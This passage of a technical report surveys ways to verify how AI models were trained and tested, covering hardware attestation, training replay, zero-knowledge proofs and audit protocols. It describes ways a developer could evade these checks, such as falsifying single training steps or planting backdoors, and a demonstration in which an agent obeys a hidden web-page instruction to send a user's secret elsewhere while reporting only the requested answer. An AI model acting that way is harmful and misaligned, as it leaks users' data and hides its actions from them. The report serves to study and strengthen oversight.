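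If the evaluator checks that every report comes from a different machine, a cheat would still need signing keys from 1,250 servers to fake the whole training cluster. Faking a safety test that fits on one server takes only one stolen key, so in this respect attestation is weaker evidence for a test than for a large training run. Checking that the machines are different is harder if the reports hide which chip signed them, so an anonymous scheme needs another way to detect reused keys.

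Ansari notes that some states have laboratories able to open a chip and alter its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips one by one is implausible even for them. Ansari is more worried about a back door added during design, manufacture or packaging, which would spread to a whole production run. A state could also press a vendor to certify false keys. Gloria Z thinks such collusion is not far-fetched when national security is at stake, and that relying only on vendors from one country is probably unacceptable.

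Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all have their headquarters in the United States, so a Chinese inspector checking an American training run would have reason to doubt their certificates. An American inspector in China might trust the certificates but would worry that the operator had tampered with the machines. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a workshop that included hardware-security researchers, lists protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge.

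### Patches, second vendors and open designs

Gloria Z argues that the flaws are numerous but fixable, and that years of attack and repair can build justified confidence. AMD's record gives this some support. Its notice *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) covers a flaw that requires physical access. AMD could have declined to act for that reason, but it began releasing fixes nine months before publishing the notice. The argument is weaker for memory encryption, because DDRop exploits a gap in the hardware, and closing it properly probably means replacing chips. Revoking a stolen key also can't help until someone notices the theft.

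Another remedy is to run the same job on hardware from two vendors and accept the result only if both agree. This improves integrity but weakens confidentiality. Suppose each vendor's protection has a 10% chance of being broken, independently of the other. A developer that wants to fake the result has to break both, and the chance of that is 1%. But the weights and the test questions are now in two places, so the chance that at least one copy leaks rises from 10% to 19%.

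The 1% figure is also too optimistic, because TEE.fail and DDRop each affected both Intel and AMD. Using two vendors helps only if each vendor's hardware runs the whole computation separately. Combining an Intel processor with an NVIDIA GPU does not help, because the evaluator then depends on both, and TEE.fail undermined the GPU's attestation through the processor. Running everything twice is practical for a safety test but hardly for a 35-day training run, where recomputing a few samples on hardware the evaluator trusts would take less compute.

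Publishing the design of a chip's firmware and circuits lets anyone look for mistakes or back doors in them. OpenTitan is a published design for a security chip, and Caliptra is a published design for a root of trust built into larger processors. Gloria Z notes that some open designs are already in commercial products, including Chromebooks. The evaluator still has to confirm that the factory followed the published design. Gloria Z concedes that manufacturing and supply chains remain opaque, but compares open chips to the Linux kernel, which rivals share because they can all read it.

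Another approach means the factory doesn't have to choose a key. A circuit called a physically unclonable function turns tiny manufacturing differences between chips into a number that is hard to reproduce elsewhere. The chip can derive its private key from this number whenever it needs it, so there is no list of keys at the factory to steal. Gloria Z sees this as a way to avoid trusting vendors about where keys come from, but I would not go that far.

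Somebody still has to record which public keys belong to genuine chips, and whoever keeps that record could add a false key. Ansari also notes that the security and feasibility of using these circuits to identify AI chips need more research.

Ansari proposes a lower standard, under which chips do not have to be tamper-proof if tampering leaves evidence that an inspector can find later. The International Atomic Energy Agency works on the same principle. It cannot make the diversion of nuclear material impossible, but it can make detection likely. For AI chips, inspectors could cut open a random sample or compare serial numbers with a register. This would deter a state that fears exposure, as long as it lets inspectors in. It would be less effective against the memory attacks, because a device between the processor and the memory need not leave a mark on the chip, so seals would have to cover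 the whole server.

Some vendors are starting to build tamper detection into the chip. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes a new family of AMD chips with a layer of sensors bonded to the back of the silicon. If someone removes the layer, the chip will not start. AMD cautions that tamper-resistant does not mean tamper-proof. The chips are meant for uses such as defence systems and network equipment, not for training large models, and AMD does not expect to have samples until the second half of 2027.

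## Proving how a model was trained

An attestation can show that a machine loaded the declared training program, but not that the program ran to the end or produced the weights the developer later presents. The most direct remedy is to have the protected hardware sign a record of the training and its result as well. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) runs the training inside a TEE, which then signs a statement tying the dataset, the model's design and the training settings to the finished model. An evaluator can use this statement to establish which data produced which weights, but only if they trust the chip and don't suspect that the developer has extracted its key.

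However, training is arithmetic, so anyone with the same inputs can repeat it on hardware they choose. Repeating the example's full 35-day run would cost as much as the original, so researchers have looked for ways to repeat only a small, random part.

### Commit, sample, replay

Training proceeds in steps. In each step, the program measures the model's errors on a batch of examples and adjusts the weights slightly. The result depends only on the weights at the start of the step, the batch, the settings, and some running averages called the optimiser state. If the developer saves these at intervals, anyone with a saved copy (a checkpoint) can repeat the steps that followed.

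*SciCheck* (2026), a scheme for checking published research, turns this into a procedure:

1. The developer fixes the code, data and starting weights before training, and divides the run into segments of a few steps each.
2. For each segment it records a checkpoint at the start, the list of examples used, and the weights at the end.
3. After each pass through the dataset it hashes these records into a Merkle tree and publishes the root.
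4. The evaluator draws segments at random, using a value that did not exist when the developer published the root, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain.
5. The developer hands over the records for those segments. The evaluator checks them against the root, reruns the steps and compares the resulting weights with the recorded ones.

The evaluator must draw the segments after the developer has made its commitment, because a developer that knew them in advance could compute those honestly and invent the rest. After the draw, the developer can delete the segments that were not drawn, so it never stores more than the checkpoints from one pass plus the drawn segments. This would save little storage for a large language model, which sees most of its data only once or a few times, unless the developer published roots more often. In *OVIG* (2026), the developer commits to its checkpoints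 only after the whole run, but the task description fixes the batch order beforehand, so the developer cannot choose convenient data afterwards.

Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced the underlying method in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). They wanted the owner of a stolen model to be able to prove having trained it, and a customer to be able to check training that it had paid somebody else to do. Their log holds the weights at successive points, the data used to get from each point to the next, signatures of that data, and the settings. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the test for a valid log in one line, which has to hold for every entry:

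distance(recorded next weights, recomputed next weights) ≤ ε

The number ε is a tolerance for small differences between honest runs. Researchers soon questioned whether the method was secure, for example in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022).

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* applied the idea to AI governance. It proposed that AI chips occasionally save a record of the weights in their memory, that developers keep enough information to prove which training run those weights came from, and that inspectors examine a sample of chips. With proof-of-learning alone, the developer decides what to log. A record made by the chip lets inspectors check the developer's log against it, but again requires trusting the chip.

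In all of these schemes, somebody has to see the weights and data of the sampled segments to rerun them. The developer in the running example wants to keep both secret. The later designs differ mainly in who reruns the segments and where.

### How many checks are enough

Suppose the developer falsified a fraction f of the steps, and the evaluator checks n steps at random. Each check misses the fraud with probability 1 − f, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of catching it is therefore

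1 − (1 − f)^n

If the run in the example takes 100,000 steps of about 30 seconds each, the formula gives these chances:

| Falsified steps | f | 300 checks | 3,000 checks | 30,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |

The formula lets the evaluator draw the same step twice. Avoiding repeats would raise the figures in the last column slightly.

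Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, stresses that the number of checks needed to detect a given fraction of falsified steps does not depend on the size of the run. If 300 checks find nothing, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the developer falsified less than 1% of the steps, whether there were a hundred thousand or ten million. In the example, repeating 300 steps takes 0.3% of the original computation, or two and a half hours on the full cluster. But reliably catching just ten falsified steps, as in the lower rows, would mean repeating almost a third of the run.

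Which row matters depends on what the developer might want to hide. To appear to stay under a legal compute threshold, it would have to understate its computing by a large amount, which is easy to catch. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) calculates how many checks it takes to catch a developer that trains on more data than it declared. If the developer used twice as much, half of its training steps contain undeclared examples, and seven checks catch it with 99% probability. If it used 10% more, 49 checks give the same probability.

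A developer that wants to plant a back door needs far fewer steps. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) cites research finding that the number of poisoned examples needed to corrupt a language model stays nearly constant as models grow. Poisoned examples therefore make up a smaller fraction of larger runs, so random sampling is least likely to catch them in the models that evaluators care about most.

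A developer could replace the entire model by falsifying a single step. It could train another model in secret and, at step 60,000, record a jump from the declared weights to the secret ones. Every other step would replay correctly, and 300 random checks would have a 0.3% chance of finding the jump. The jump would be much larger than an ordinary step, so the evaluator should also replay the steps in which the weights moved furthest, which requires a trustworthy record of those distances. To avoid a conspicuous jump, the developer would have to spread the change over many falsified steps, which random checks are good at detecting.

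*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on how much a cheat gains from a small f. It studied differential privacy, in which noise added during training hides the influence of any one person's data. The noise makes the model worse, so a company might secretly steer its model towards one trained without it. The paper tested three ways of doing this on six tasks. Falsifying up to 50 steps, less than 1% of each language-model run, improved the model by less than one point on five tasks and by about 2.3 points on the other. That is reassuring about a company that only wants a better model. But the paper's worst-case calculation shows that the same number of falsified steps, aimed repeatedly at one person's records, could weaken that person's privacy guarantee by a factor of hundreds.

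### Why honest reruns disagree

The formula assumes that a check always detects a falsified step. But an honest rerun often gives slightly different weights, because computers round and the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, if a computer that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

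A GPU splits long sums among thousands of threads and often adds their results in whatever order they finish. A different type of GPU may split the sum differently. Two honest runs of the same step can therefore differ in the last digits, and these differences grow over many steps. Starting each replay from a recorded checkpoint keeps them small. *SciCheck* compares the remaining difference with the distance the weights moved during the segment.

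The evaluator still has to choose a tolerance. Ge and colleagues faced this problem with a system in which a TEE on an ordinary processor checks random steps computed by an untrusted GPU. Requiring exact agreement would have rejected every honest run. The two results differed very slightly on most steps, but by about ten times as much on rare ones. If the tolerance fits only the ordinary steps, an honest run fails when the TEE checks a rare one. Raising it to fit the rare steps lets a cheat deviate by that much on every step.

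A cheat could use that room to push the weights slightly in a chosen direction, repeatedly, while staying within the tolerance. Then f could be 100% and any number of checks would find nothing. Ge and colleagues respond by adding up the discrepancies on all checked steps and stopping the run when the total exceeds a fixed limit. They also repeat unusual steps at higher precision. In tests that fine-tuned small language models, training with the whole system took 4.4–14.9% longer than ordinary GPU training with the same privacy noise. Doing all of the training inside the processor's TEE took eight to nine times as long.

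Another option is to prevent the disagreement by forcing the GPUs to add in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that this slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100 GPUs by 1.6% with texts of 2,048 tokens (word fragments), 3.9% with 4,096 and 8.2% with 8,192. Cankaya proposes keeping the developer's order where possible and recording everything that determines it, such as the chip model, the software versions and how the developer split the work between chips, so that the evaluator's computer can imitate it. Cankaya has shown this for a 4-billion-parameter model answering prompts, using a program that is not yet built for speed.

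Exact replay would let the evaluator drop the tolerance and investigate every mismatch. Some mismatches would still be innocent, because chips occasionally miscalculate without reporting an error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the rate at one such error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. The run in the example uses 8.4 million GPU-hours, so the evaluator should expect between 84 and 840 of these errors. A cheat could blame a deliberate change on the hardware, and nobody has yet developed a reliable test to tell the two apart.

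### Replay on the developer's own machines

Liu and Sharma keep most of the developer's secrets by doing the replay where the training happens. A small program, the attestor, runs beside the training software and writes a log for the evaluator. It does the following at every step:

1. It records a fingerprint of the current weights, a hash of the optimiser state and a hash of the batch.
2. The training software carries out the step, and the attestor records the new weights and optimiser state in the same way.
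3. Only now does the attestor draw a random number, which gives the step a 1% chance of a check.
4. If the draw selects the step, the attestor restores the earlier state, runs the declared training function and compares the results.
5. It signs the record, which includes a hash of the previous one, and replaces its signing key. A thief who steals a later key cannot rewrite earlier records.

The evaluator checks the signatures, confirms that each step starts where the last one ended, and matches the final model to a fingerprint in the log. One processor core is enough for this. The evaluator needs the starting weights and the final model, so a developer that keeps its weights secret would have to arrange for this part of the check to run in a protected environment.

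The fingerprint makes it practical to record every step. Saving or hashing billions of weights each time would be slow, so the attestor multiplies each row of weights by a set of fixed random vectors and hashes the much shorter result. Suppose this reduces a row of 1,000 weights to 10 numbers. A cheat can change the row without changing the 10 numbers, but only by altering at least 11 weights. When the attestor checks a step, it also compares one randomly chosen weight, and the more weights a cheat has altered, the more likely this comparison is to find one.

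Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, using two GPUs for the largest. The system made those two-GPU runs up to 19% longer and increased their memory use by up to 11%. When Liu and Sharma swapped, added or removed as much training text as earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning, the system caught the change almost every time with checks on 1% of steps. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud's 2023 statistical method, which looks for signs that a model has briefly memorised data it has just trained on, could not reliably detect added text.

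The mathematical guarantee is weaker than these results. At a 1% checking rate, the attestor has at most a 63% chance of detecting a cheat that falsifies 100 steps, and a 1% chance of detecting a single jump to another model. The proof does not rule out a cheat that almost always passes by altering only a few weights, chosen so that the fingerprint stays the same. Liu and Sharma therefore attacked their own fingerprint on the 100-million-parameter model. They tried to change the model's answers to selected texts without changing the fingerprint, but every attempt they report showed up in the fingerprint. This is good evidence that simple attacks fail, but the model was about 4,000 times smaller than a 405-billion-parameter one.

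The log also contains a hash of every short run of tokens in the training data. The evaluator can use these hashes to check whether a particular text was present, and a negative answer is as well supported as a positive one. In the running example, the evaluator could hash each prohibited biological sequence and look for a match. The search finds only exact matches, so a developer could defeat it by making small changes throughout the text.

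The design's main weakness is that the attestor runs on a computer that the developer controls. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot copy, alter or imitate it, because they have scrambled its code to hide the keys inside. But the developer has unlimited time to reverse-engineer the program, and Liu and Sharma describe their protection against interference by other Python code as only "best-effort". These protections may be enough for their immediate purpose, a public leaderboard of research models, but a company trying to avoid a legal threshold would have much more to gain from cheating. The evaluator could insist that the attestor run inside a TEE, but would then have to trust the chip maker again. Liu and Sharma also allow for a version in which the attestor proves its own work cryptographically, but the speeds they measured are for the scrambled program.

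### Zero-knowledge proofs of sampled steps

A zero-knowledge proof of the training would keep the weights and data secret without relying on a scrambled program or a protected chip. The obstacle has been the computation required. In 2023 Shavit judged that such proofs could not cope with long sequences of updates to models with billions of parameters. Baker and colleagues later reported an estimated overhead of 5×10^5, which would make the 35-day run take about 48,000 years on the same hardware. The largest demonstration of proofs for training that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found covers one step of fine-tuning on a 13-billion-parameter model, in which only a small set of added weights was adjusted. The demonstration took about 250 seconds.

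Earlier systems also convert the model's numbers to a form of whole-number arithmetic that suits the proof, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU carried out. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose checking the GPU's own arithmetic, including its rounding, and proving only randomly chosen pieces of it.

Before training, the developer publishes a single hash:

h = H(H(arch_spec) ∥ MerkleRoot(dataset) ∥ MerkleRoot(w0))

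H is a hash function, ∥ means joining values end to end, and w0 is the starting weights. arch_spec is a machine-readable description of one training step. It lists the model's layers, the number format, the way the GPUs exchange data, and the random seed that sets the order of the examples. The evaluator never sees this description, so the model's design stays secret. If the seed is long and secret, it serves the same purpose as the random string in a commitment. The two Merkle roots let the developer open one example or one layer at a time.

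The rest of the protocol runs as follows:

1. The evaluator picks random examples from the committed dataset. The developer trains on them for one step, starting from w0, and proves that it followed the description. This ties the published hash to a real calculation.
2. At every later step, the GPUs hash six intermediate results in each layer. The developer publishes the roots, and each step's entry includes a hash of the one before.
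3. A device on the network between the servers hashes the data that passes through it.
4. The evaluator signs the latest entry in the chain, which fixes everything up to that point. It then picks a step, one of the recorded results, and random positions within that result.
5. The developer loads the stored weights for that step and repeats the calculation on its GPUs. It feeds the values into a proof program, which produces a zero-knowledge proof that they match the published roots and that the arithmetic is correct.

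The network device is needed because the developer produces all the other hashes itself. Without an independent check, the developer could publish consistent hashes for a training run that its cluster never carried out. Ideally, the evaluator owns the device. A network card that attests to its own firmware would be easier to install but less secure against a capable attacker. Either kind can also count training steps, because servers sharing a run have to exchange data at every step. If the device counts 110,000 exchanges and the developer declared 100,000 steps, the evaluator can detect the discrepancy without cryptography.

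Most of a training step consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Each entry in the result comes from one row and one column. For example, the row (2, 3) and the column (4, 5) give 2×4 + 3×5 = 23. The proof shows that the row, the column and the 23 all belong to the published roots and that the sum is right, without revealing any of these numbers. The evaluator asks for 4,605 random entries from a table. If 1% of the table's entries are wrong, the chance that the sample misses all of them is about 1 in 10^20.

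This sampling accounts for most of the drop in overhead from 5×10^5 to a few per cent, because the developer has to prove far less. The evaluator gets only statistical assurance in return, since a falsified step that the evaluator never picks goes undetected unless it leaves a trace in the network traffic.

The proofs can also enforce limits by including a running total of the operations so far. A developer that committed to a maximum of 3×10^25 operations could not produce a valid proof for a step that took the total over it. To check the content of the data, the developer could run a public classifier on randomly chosen examples inside the proof and show that it flags less than an agreed share of them. These checks would test whether the configuration meets the rules, which replay alone does not do.

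Few of the costs were measured. The estimates in the table are for a model like Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and a training budget of $100 million.

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from fixing the order of additions | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model, then applied to the larger one |
| Slowdown from hashing at every step | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for optimised software; a simpler version adds 1.6–3.3% |
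| Stored weights for 100 steps | 81 TB | Calculated, at 810 GB per copy |
| Total slowdown of training | 2–10% | Estimate |
| Proof of one complete step | 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs, about $14,000 | Estimate |
| Proofs for a mix of small and large checks over the whole run | $326,000, or 0.33% of the budget | Estimate |
| Time until a deployable prototype | About 36 months | Estimate |

The total of 2–10% may be too low. The measurement covers a setup in which each GPU stores a share of the weights. The largest runs also split single multiplications between GPUs, and fixing the order of additions in these split multiplications with current software cuts connection speed by 64% or 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say in one place that this could add 6–10% to each step, and in another that the effect is probably small because the GPUs can calculate while they wait for data. They propose software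 to solve the problem but have not built it.

If each step takes 30 seconds and the developer stores the weights from only the last 100 steps, an evaluator has 50 minutes to check a step before the developer overwrites its weights. To check an older step, the evaluator has to wait while the developer replays the run from a saved checkpoint. Keeping the weights from all 100,000 steps would take 81,000 TB.

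A bigger gap is that nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof, in the GPU's own arithmetic, of a full language model's backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights at each training step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this proof the riskiest of their 13 open problems and set a model of one million parameters as the first target. They accept that a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol. The network device also has an unsolved problem, since NVIDIA's communication software has no stable format that would let an evaluator match the traffic to the hashed results. The paper makes a good case that the overhead could be acceptable, but its title overstates what anyone has shown.

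The design also leaves out several things that developers of leading models do:

- **Mixture-of-experts models.** These send each token to a few specialised parts of the network. The model makes that choice while running, so the arch_spec cannot fix it in advance.
- **Reinforcement learning.** Here the model learns from its own answers, so the evaluator would also have to check how the model produced those answers and how the developer scored them.
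- **Training across several data centres.** Different parties may control the connections, and their records would have to agree.
- **Traffic inside a server.** The network device cannot see data that passes between GPUs over NVLink.

DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are both mixture-of-experts models. Reinforcement learning is also an increasingly important source of a model's abilities. If the developer in the example proved its pre-training (the long initial phase) and then applied reinforcement learning, the hash of the finished model would not match the last entry in the chain. The evaluator could tell that the model had changed since pre-training, but not how.

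### Recomputing in a sealed room

Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, considers a harder case in which the developer and the evaluator are rival states. Neither would trust a chip that the other could have tampered with. Cankaya sees little hope of building a chip that both would accept, because nuclear arms-control researchers tried for three decades and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. Cankaya's design therefore lets each side rely on its own hardware and has the machines check one another.

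1. Simple devices on the data centre's network cables hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the evaluator. A splitter in the optical fibre gives the developer an identical copy, so it can confirm that nothing else is leaving.
2. The developer keeps the traffic, or the means to reproduce it, with a list of what each part was.
3. The evaluator later picks hashes at random. The developer feeds the matching data into an isolated room in its own data centre.
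4. At least three sets of computers in the room repeat the work separately. The developer trusts one set, the evaluator another, and a third party the last.
5. The room releases a short verdict only if all of them agree, and both sides see exactly what comes out.

Both sides only need to inspect the parts that control where data goes, such as fibre splitters and one-way links. These contain no software or logic, and a splitter can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together. The computers in the room can use fast AI chips that nobody trusts. A small trusted device gives such a chip the inputs but withholds the result the developer claimed, so a compromised chip can't just return it.

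The room is sealed because using several suppliers' hardware would otherwise raise the risk of a leak. No machine can send anything out alone, but a machine can still leak one bit of information each time it blocks the verdict by disagreeing on purpose. The two sides would have to agree on how many such disagreements to tolerate.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also want a device on the network, but they replace the room with a proof. Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a second option, to adopt if they become practical. The room should be faster to deploy. Cankaya wants a system that people can add to existing data centres within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1%, while Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect specially designed chips to take six to ten years. Cankaya's figures are targets, and the paper is a working draft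 in which Cankaya invites experts to find mistakes. Companies already sell equipment that copies network traffic, and stock exchanges use it, but nobody has built the complete system or tested it against a determined attacker.

The design suits running a model better than training one. When a model answers prompts, the prompts and answers enter and leave a group of a few hundred chips over connections slow enough to record easily. In training, the chips exchange far more data over much faster internal networks. The evaluator could treat the whole cluster as one unit and record only the data that enters and leaves it. Otherwise it would have to tap the internal connections, probably recording random portions of the traffic, and engineers are still testing whether they can reliably split the light in such fast links.

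The closed box makes each check slow. If the 10,000 chips in the example send out a checkpoint once an hour, the smallest piece of training the room can verify is one hour of the whole cluster's work. Cankaya suggests that the room might need only three server racks. If each rack held 72 chips as fast as the originals, repeating that hour would take almost six days. Ten checks would take 58 days, longer than the run itself, and would give a 95% chance of catching a developer only if it had falsified at least a quarter of the run. To do better, the room would need many more chips, or the developer would have to release checkpoints much more often.

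## Proving that a safety evaluation ran on a particular model

The second half of the developer's claim is that the finished model passed a safety test. To rely on this, an outsider needs to know which weights were tested, what the test was, what the score was, and whether the public is now using the same weights. A published score does not establish any of this, because the developer could have tested a more cautious version of the model or left out the questions the model failed.

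*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposed certifying evaluation results with zkSNARKs, which are zero-knowledge cryptographic proofs that are short and quick to check. A developer would produce proofs for the model's answers to a whole set of test questions and package them into a certificate. Producing these proofs was far too slow for large language models at the time, and a year later a group at Cambridge tried protected hardware instead.

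### The Attestable Audits protocol

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, run the test inside a TEE to which the developer and the evaluator each send encrypted files. The evaluator first agrees the test program and the questions with a regulator. The protocol then runs as follows:

1. **Prepare the model.** If the model is too large for the TEE, the developer can have a TEE shrink it by storing each weight in fewer bits, which engineers call quantisation. The TEE hashes both versions and signs a statement that the small one came from the large one.
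2. **Load the model and the test.** A fresh TEE starts from a published software image, generates a key pair, and attests to the image and the public key. The developer checks this attestation and uses the key to send its encrypted weights. The evaluator does the same with the test program and questions.
3. **Run the test.** The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, which stops malicious code in the test or the model from interfering with the rest of the software. The test program outputs a single overall score.
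4. **Publish the result.** The TEE hashes the model and the test, signs a statement that ties both hashes to the score, and publishes it in a transparency log. It then shuts down.
5. **Serve the model.** A TEE that answers the public fetches the statements from the log and hashes the weights that the developer loads. If the hash is not that of the tested model, the TEE stops. Otherwise, each answer comes with a signed record of the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the score.

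| Party | Learns | Does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The score and the hash of the test | The questions |
| Evaluator | The score and the hash of the model | The weights, or the model's individual answers |
| Regulator | The test, the score and the hash of the model | The weights |
| User | The score, both hashes, and the user's own conversation | The weights and the questions |
| Cloud company that runs the machine | The score and both hashes | The contents of the encrypted files, if the TEE is secure |

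Releasing only one number protects the weights by limiting how much a test program can leak. A count of correct answers out of 500 has 501 possible values, so it carries less than 9 bits of information. A program that could output a separate pass-or-fail result for each question could leak 500 bits of the weights on every run. But releasing only the score also prevents the evaluator from reading what the model wrote.

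A user who gets a dangerous answer from a model with a passing score can give a regulator the signed record from the last step as evidence that the test missed something. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such records in court after an accident to prove that the model driving the car was the one that evaluators had tested.

The published listing of the protocol contains a mistake. The text describes a signature over the model, the test and the score, but in the listing the TEE signs only the model and the test. In a system built from the listing, whoever runs the machine could change the score on its way to the log without invalidating the signature. A working system would have to include the score in the signed data. The listing also omits protection against replayed messages, as Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge.

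### What the prototype measured

Schnabl and colleagues built the protocol on Nitro Enclaves, the TEEs from AWS, Amazon's cloud division. AWS makes the protected hardware and runs the machines, so all the evidence depends on trusting one company. They tested the protocol on Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters stored in 4 bits each. The model answered multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, summarised news articles, and replied to messages that included attempts to provoke toxic answers. Each benchmark had 500 prompts.

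| | Enclave, 4 processor cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per weight | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The enclave itself reduced speed by only 10%. Most of the slowdown came from running the model on a CPU, since these enclaves cannot use a GPU. The enclave also roughly doubled the price because it needed a larger server. Schnabl and colleagues put the extra cost over a GPU at 21.7 times, but that figure matches the cost of the CPU without an enclave. By their prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

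The cost is still small in absolute terms. If the model wrote 1,000 tokens for each of 500 questions, the test would take just over three days and cost $29 in the enclave, compared with 41 minutes and 60 cents on the GPU. Memory is a harder limit, because a 405-billion-parameter model is about 50 times the size of the one in the prototype.

The enclave did not cause the lower MMLU score. With 500 questions, chance alone typically moves an accuracy near 50% by about two percentage points, so the scores from the three processor runs are hard to tell apart. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the GPU's higher score to its more precise weights and a different limit on how much text the model could handle.

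### GPUs, outside tools and real evaluators

Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on protected GPUs to cost about five times as much as ordinary GPU inference (running a trained model to get answers). That estimate now looks too high, because protection slowed large models only slightly on the B200s that Asad and Grunseid tested. Memory remains the obstacle for the largest models.

Unlike the Cambridge prototype, the Gemini pilot used a commercial model and real evaluators, but it was less open than the protocol requires. Schnabl and colleagues want anyone to be able to rebuild the software image, whereas in the pilot outsiders had to trust Google for part of the link between the model and the result.

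*AViD Workshop 2026* reports that Koen van der Veen of OpenMined, which wrote the pilot's software, had presented the approach in May as a way to support tests whose questions are sensitive or even classified. An evaluator that tests for knowledge of biological weapons could hardly send its questions to a developer unencrypted.

The sandbox is a problem for tests of AI agents because the agents need to search the web or call other services. Each call sends information out of the TEE, possibly including part of a secret question. An evaluator could adapt a system built for commercial AI services and described in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026). In that system, before any user data leaves the TEE, the software must record the exact content, the recipient and the reason in a log that the user can read.

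In one demonstration, a user told an agent a secret and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the secret to another address. The agent obeyed and told the user only the opening hours, but the log showed what it had sent. On an H100 GPU in protected mode, recording these disclosures increased the agent's task time by 0.44%. The log reveals leaks but does not prevent them, so an evaluator would still have to replace any leaked question.

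### FlashProve

Anthropic returned to the cryptographic approach in November 2026 with FlashProve, an open-source prototype that proves that a particular model produced a particular reply. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. It works in three stages:

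1. The developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
2. After the model answers a prompt, the developer generates a proof that the committed weights lead to that answer.
3. Anyone with the commitment, the prompt, the answer and the proof can check that they fit together, without seeing the weights.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. The program loads the weights one layer at a time, so a single GPU with 80 GB of memory can produce the proofs.

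| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Preparing the commitment | 39 minutes, enough for about 16 million requests |
| Speed of proving on one H100 | About 110 tokens per second |
| Size of a proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check it, without a GPU | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| GPU time compared with ordinary prompt processing | 72 times overall, 94 times at the heaviest load |

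Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model. FlashProve takes about nine seconds. The overhead in the last row is relative to reading a prompt, which takes a GPU much less time per token than writing an answer, so the overhead relative to a whole conversation should be lower.

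Even an overhead of 72 times is practical for a safety test. For 500 requests of 1,024 tokens, one H100 would produce the proofs in about 80 minutes. The evaluator would download 9.4 GB and check everything in under two and a half hours on a 24-thread computer. Proving every answer from a popular service would be less practical, because the developer would need many times as many GPUs.

FlashProve cannot yet handle requests longer than 1,024 tokens, so it would not cover a test in which an agent works for hours on a programming task. It also works only with mixture-of-experts models, and it hides the weights but not the architecture. Anthropic warns that the time a proof takes could leak information about the weights.

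The evaluator also has to trust the checking software. Anthropic supplies a fast checker in C++ and a slower one in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The team proved in Lean that the slow checker accepts only statements that its security theorem covers. The fast checker has no such guarantee, but the two checkers agreed on every test proof. An evaluator could use the fast one routinely and the slow one in a dispute. Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, so somebody still has to compare them.

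A more basic drawback of FlashProve is that it can't keep a test secret from the developer, who runs the model and produces the proof and so sees every question. It protects only the developer's secrets, although it needs no trusted chip. Attestable Audits protects both sides' secrets, but only for people who trust the chip. An evaluator could use a TEE for the secret test and FlashProve proofs to check the public service afterwards, when ordinary questions will do. The TEE would have to calculate the FlashProve commitment itself, so that the evaluator knows the commitment belongs to the weights that were tested.

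On its own, a commitment is only a number the developer has published. Ticong points out in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that customers need to get the commitment from somebody they trust to vouch for the model's identity. A service that supplied both the commitment and the proof could commit to a cheaper model and correctly prove that this model had answered.

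### The tested model and the one in service

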